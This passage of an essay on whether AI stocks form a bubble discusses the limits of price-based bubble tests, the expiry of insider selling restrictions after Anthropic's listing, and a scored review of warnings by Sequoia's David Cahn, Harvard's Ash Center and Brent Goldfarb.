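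Even a correct signal can be useless to a seller. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the 1990s bubble to April 1995, and after two months of confirmation, an investor could have sold that summer. The Nasdaq closed at 1,005 on August 9, 1995. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and then lost almost 77%, reaching 1,185 in September 2002. Even after that fall, the index was 18% higher than when the investor might have sold.

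The end date of a bubble is no more reliable as a signal to sell. Nvidia's bubble had supposedly collapsed by September 2024, but its shares were at about $147 two months later, eight times their price in January 2023.

More fundamentally, these tests use prices without accounting for the underlying business. If a company's expected cash flows are growing explosively, its share price should too. Wang and Chen (2026) note in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $75.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Some of the rise in its share price clearly reflected real sales, but a price test can't measure how much.

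Wang and Chen propose combining price tests with estimates of what companies are worth, measures of hype and share issuance, and checks on whether spending on data centres is paying off. They would assess chips, data centres, model developers and applications separately, since one could be overpriced while another is not. The plan is sensible, but they review other people's evidence and report no results from using the plan themselves. Estimates of what a company is worth would also depend on assumptions about growth and required returns, as the calculations for Anthropic did.

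The tests also need long runs of daily prices. A private AI company may set a new price only once or twice a year, so the tests can't be run on the valuations that venture funds report. Anthropic's shares had traded for only a few weeks by early December 2026, so their price history was also too short.

### When insiders become free to sell

Investors can foresee the end of restrictions on selling like those that Anthropic's owners accepted. While the restrictions last, a fairly small number of enthusiasts can set the price. People who think the price is too high may be unable to bet on a fall, because that requires borrowing shares and few are available.

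Ofek and Richardson (2003) linked the end of the internet boom to the time when many of these restrictions expired and insiders sold. They found, as Janeway and colleagues report, that venture funds paid out more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000, over five times as much as two quarters earlier. Goldfarb and Kirsch date the Nasdaq's peak to March 2000. The insiders' selling increased the supply of shares, and if they knew more about the companies than the public did, it was also a bad sign.

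The timing is striking, but the evidence covers only one crash. Restrictions had also been ending throughout the boom, usually without a collapse. An outsider could hardly have used the payout figures to predict the crash, since the first-quarter total didn't exist until after the market had peaked.

Investors may be able to watch the same process as Anthropic's restrictions on selling expire. The public bought about 1.1 billion shares in the listing. By the second full trading day after the company reports its 2026 results, owners of up to 3.3 billion more will be allowed to sell, which could quadruple the number available for trading. If buyers at $117 are mostly a small group of enthusiasts, the price should come under pressure.

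But the dates are public. An investor who expects a fall on one of them has a reason to sell the day before, and others then have a reason to sell even earlier, so today's price should already reflect the selling that people expect. Only a surprise, such as founders or early funds selling far more than investors had assumed, should move the price much. The schedule shows when a fall could start, but it isn't a reason to expect one.

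### Three warnings, scored in late 2026

Warnings about AI can be checked like any other forecast. The three below came from people who used different methods, and enough time has passed to assess each at least partly.

| Warning | What it said | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Cahn of Sequoia, June 2024 | AI needed $600 billion of revenue to pay for its chips and was far short | Revenue has grown enormously, but spending has too | Right about the gap so far, with no prediction of when prices would fall |
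| Harvard's Ash Center, August 2024 | The hype bubble around generative AI was already deflating | Investment is at a record | Wrong about the timing |
| Brent Goldfarb, autumn 2025 | AI scored 8 out of 8 for the conditions that produce bubbles | No lasting fall in AI prices | Too early to say |

Cahn began with Nvidia's expected sales of data-centre chips, about $150 billion a year. He doubled this because chips make up only about half the cost of running a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin:

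$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

Even on generous assumptions about what the big technology companies were earning from AI, he found about $500 billion missing. The same sum with Nvidia's data-centre revenue from early 2026, which Wang and Chen give, comes to

$75.2 billion × 4 quarters × 2 × 2 = $1.2 trillion

Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI's were as high, the two together would supply about 11% of the $1.2 trillion. Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI, but the question has clearly grown.

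Cahn's calculation overstates the gap because it compares one year's revenue with the cost of chips that last longer than a year. If the chips last four years, those bought in 2024 need to bring in about $150 billion a year, which is close to what the two laboratories would earn on that assumption. The chips bought in 2025 and 2026 need to bring in additional revenue. Cahn identified a real problem, but AI companies have more time to solve it than his calculation implies.

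Cahn thought AI would create a great deal of value and that investors would bear most of the losses if spending proved excessive. He didn't tell anyone to sell. An investor who avoided AI because of his article would have passed up OpenAI at a $157 billion valuation a few months later. In October 2026, investors were discussing a valuation almost nine times as high.

The Ash Center's essay, *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, was mainly about damage that would outlast the excitement, including carbon emissions, pressure on workers and unreliable information online. Those concerns could be right even if investment didn't fall. But the essay was badly timed as a description of the market. In the first nine months of 2026, AI companies received about $427 billion of American start-up funding, according to the NVCA, more than all American start-ups raised in 2021.

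Goldfarb applied the framework from *Bubbles and Crashes*, which has a maximum score of 8. By then the idea of an AI bubble was no longer unusual, and Euronews described investors as starkly divided over it in November 2025. Technology shares sold off in October 2026, but a month later the public bought more stock in Anthropic's listing than in any previous one. If we allow two years for a crash, as Greenwood and colleagues did after each run-up they studied, Goldfarb's warning can't be proved wrong before autumn 2027.

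Three well-known warnings are too few to measure anyone's forecasting skill. Counting only warnings also leaves out the people who predicted that AI prices would keep rising, some of whom would have said the same about internet shares in 1999. In both booms, an investor who sold at the first serious warning would have missed several years of gains.
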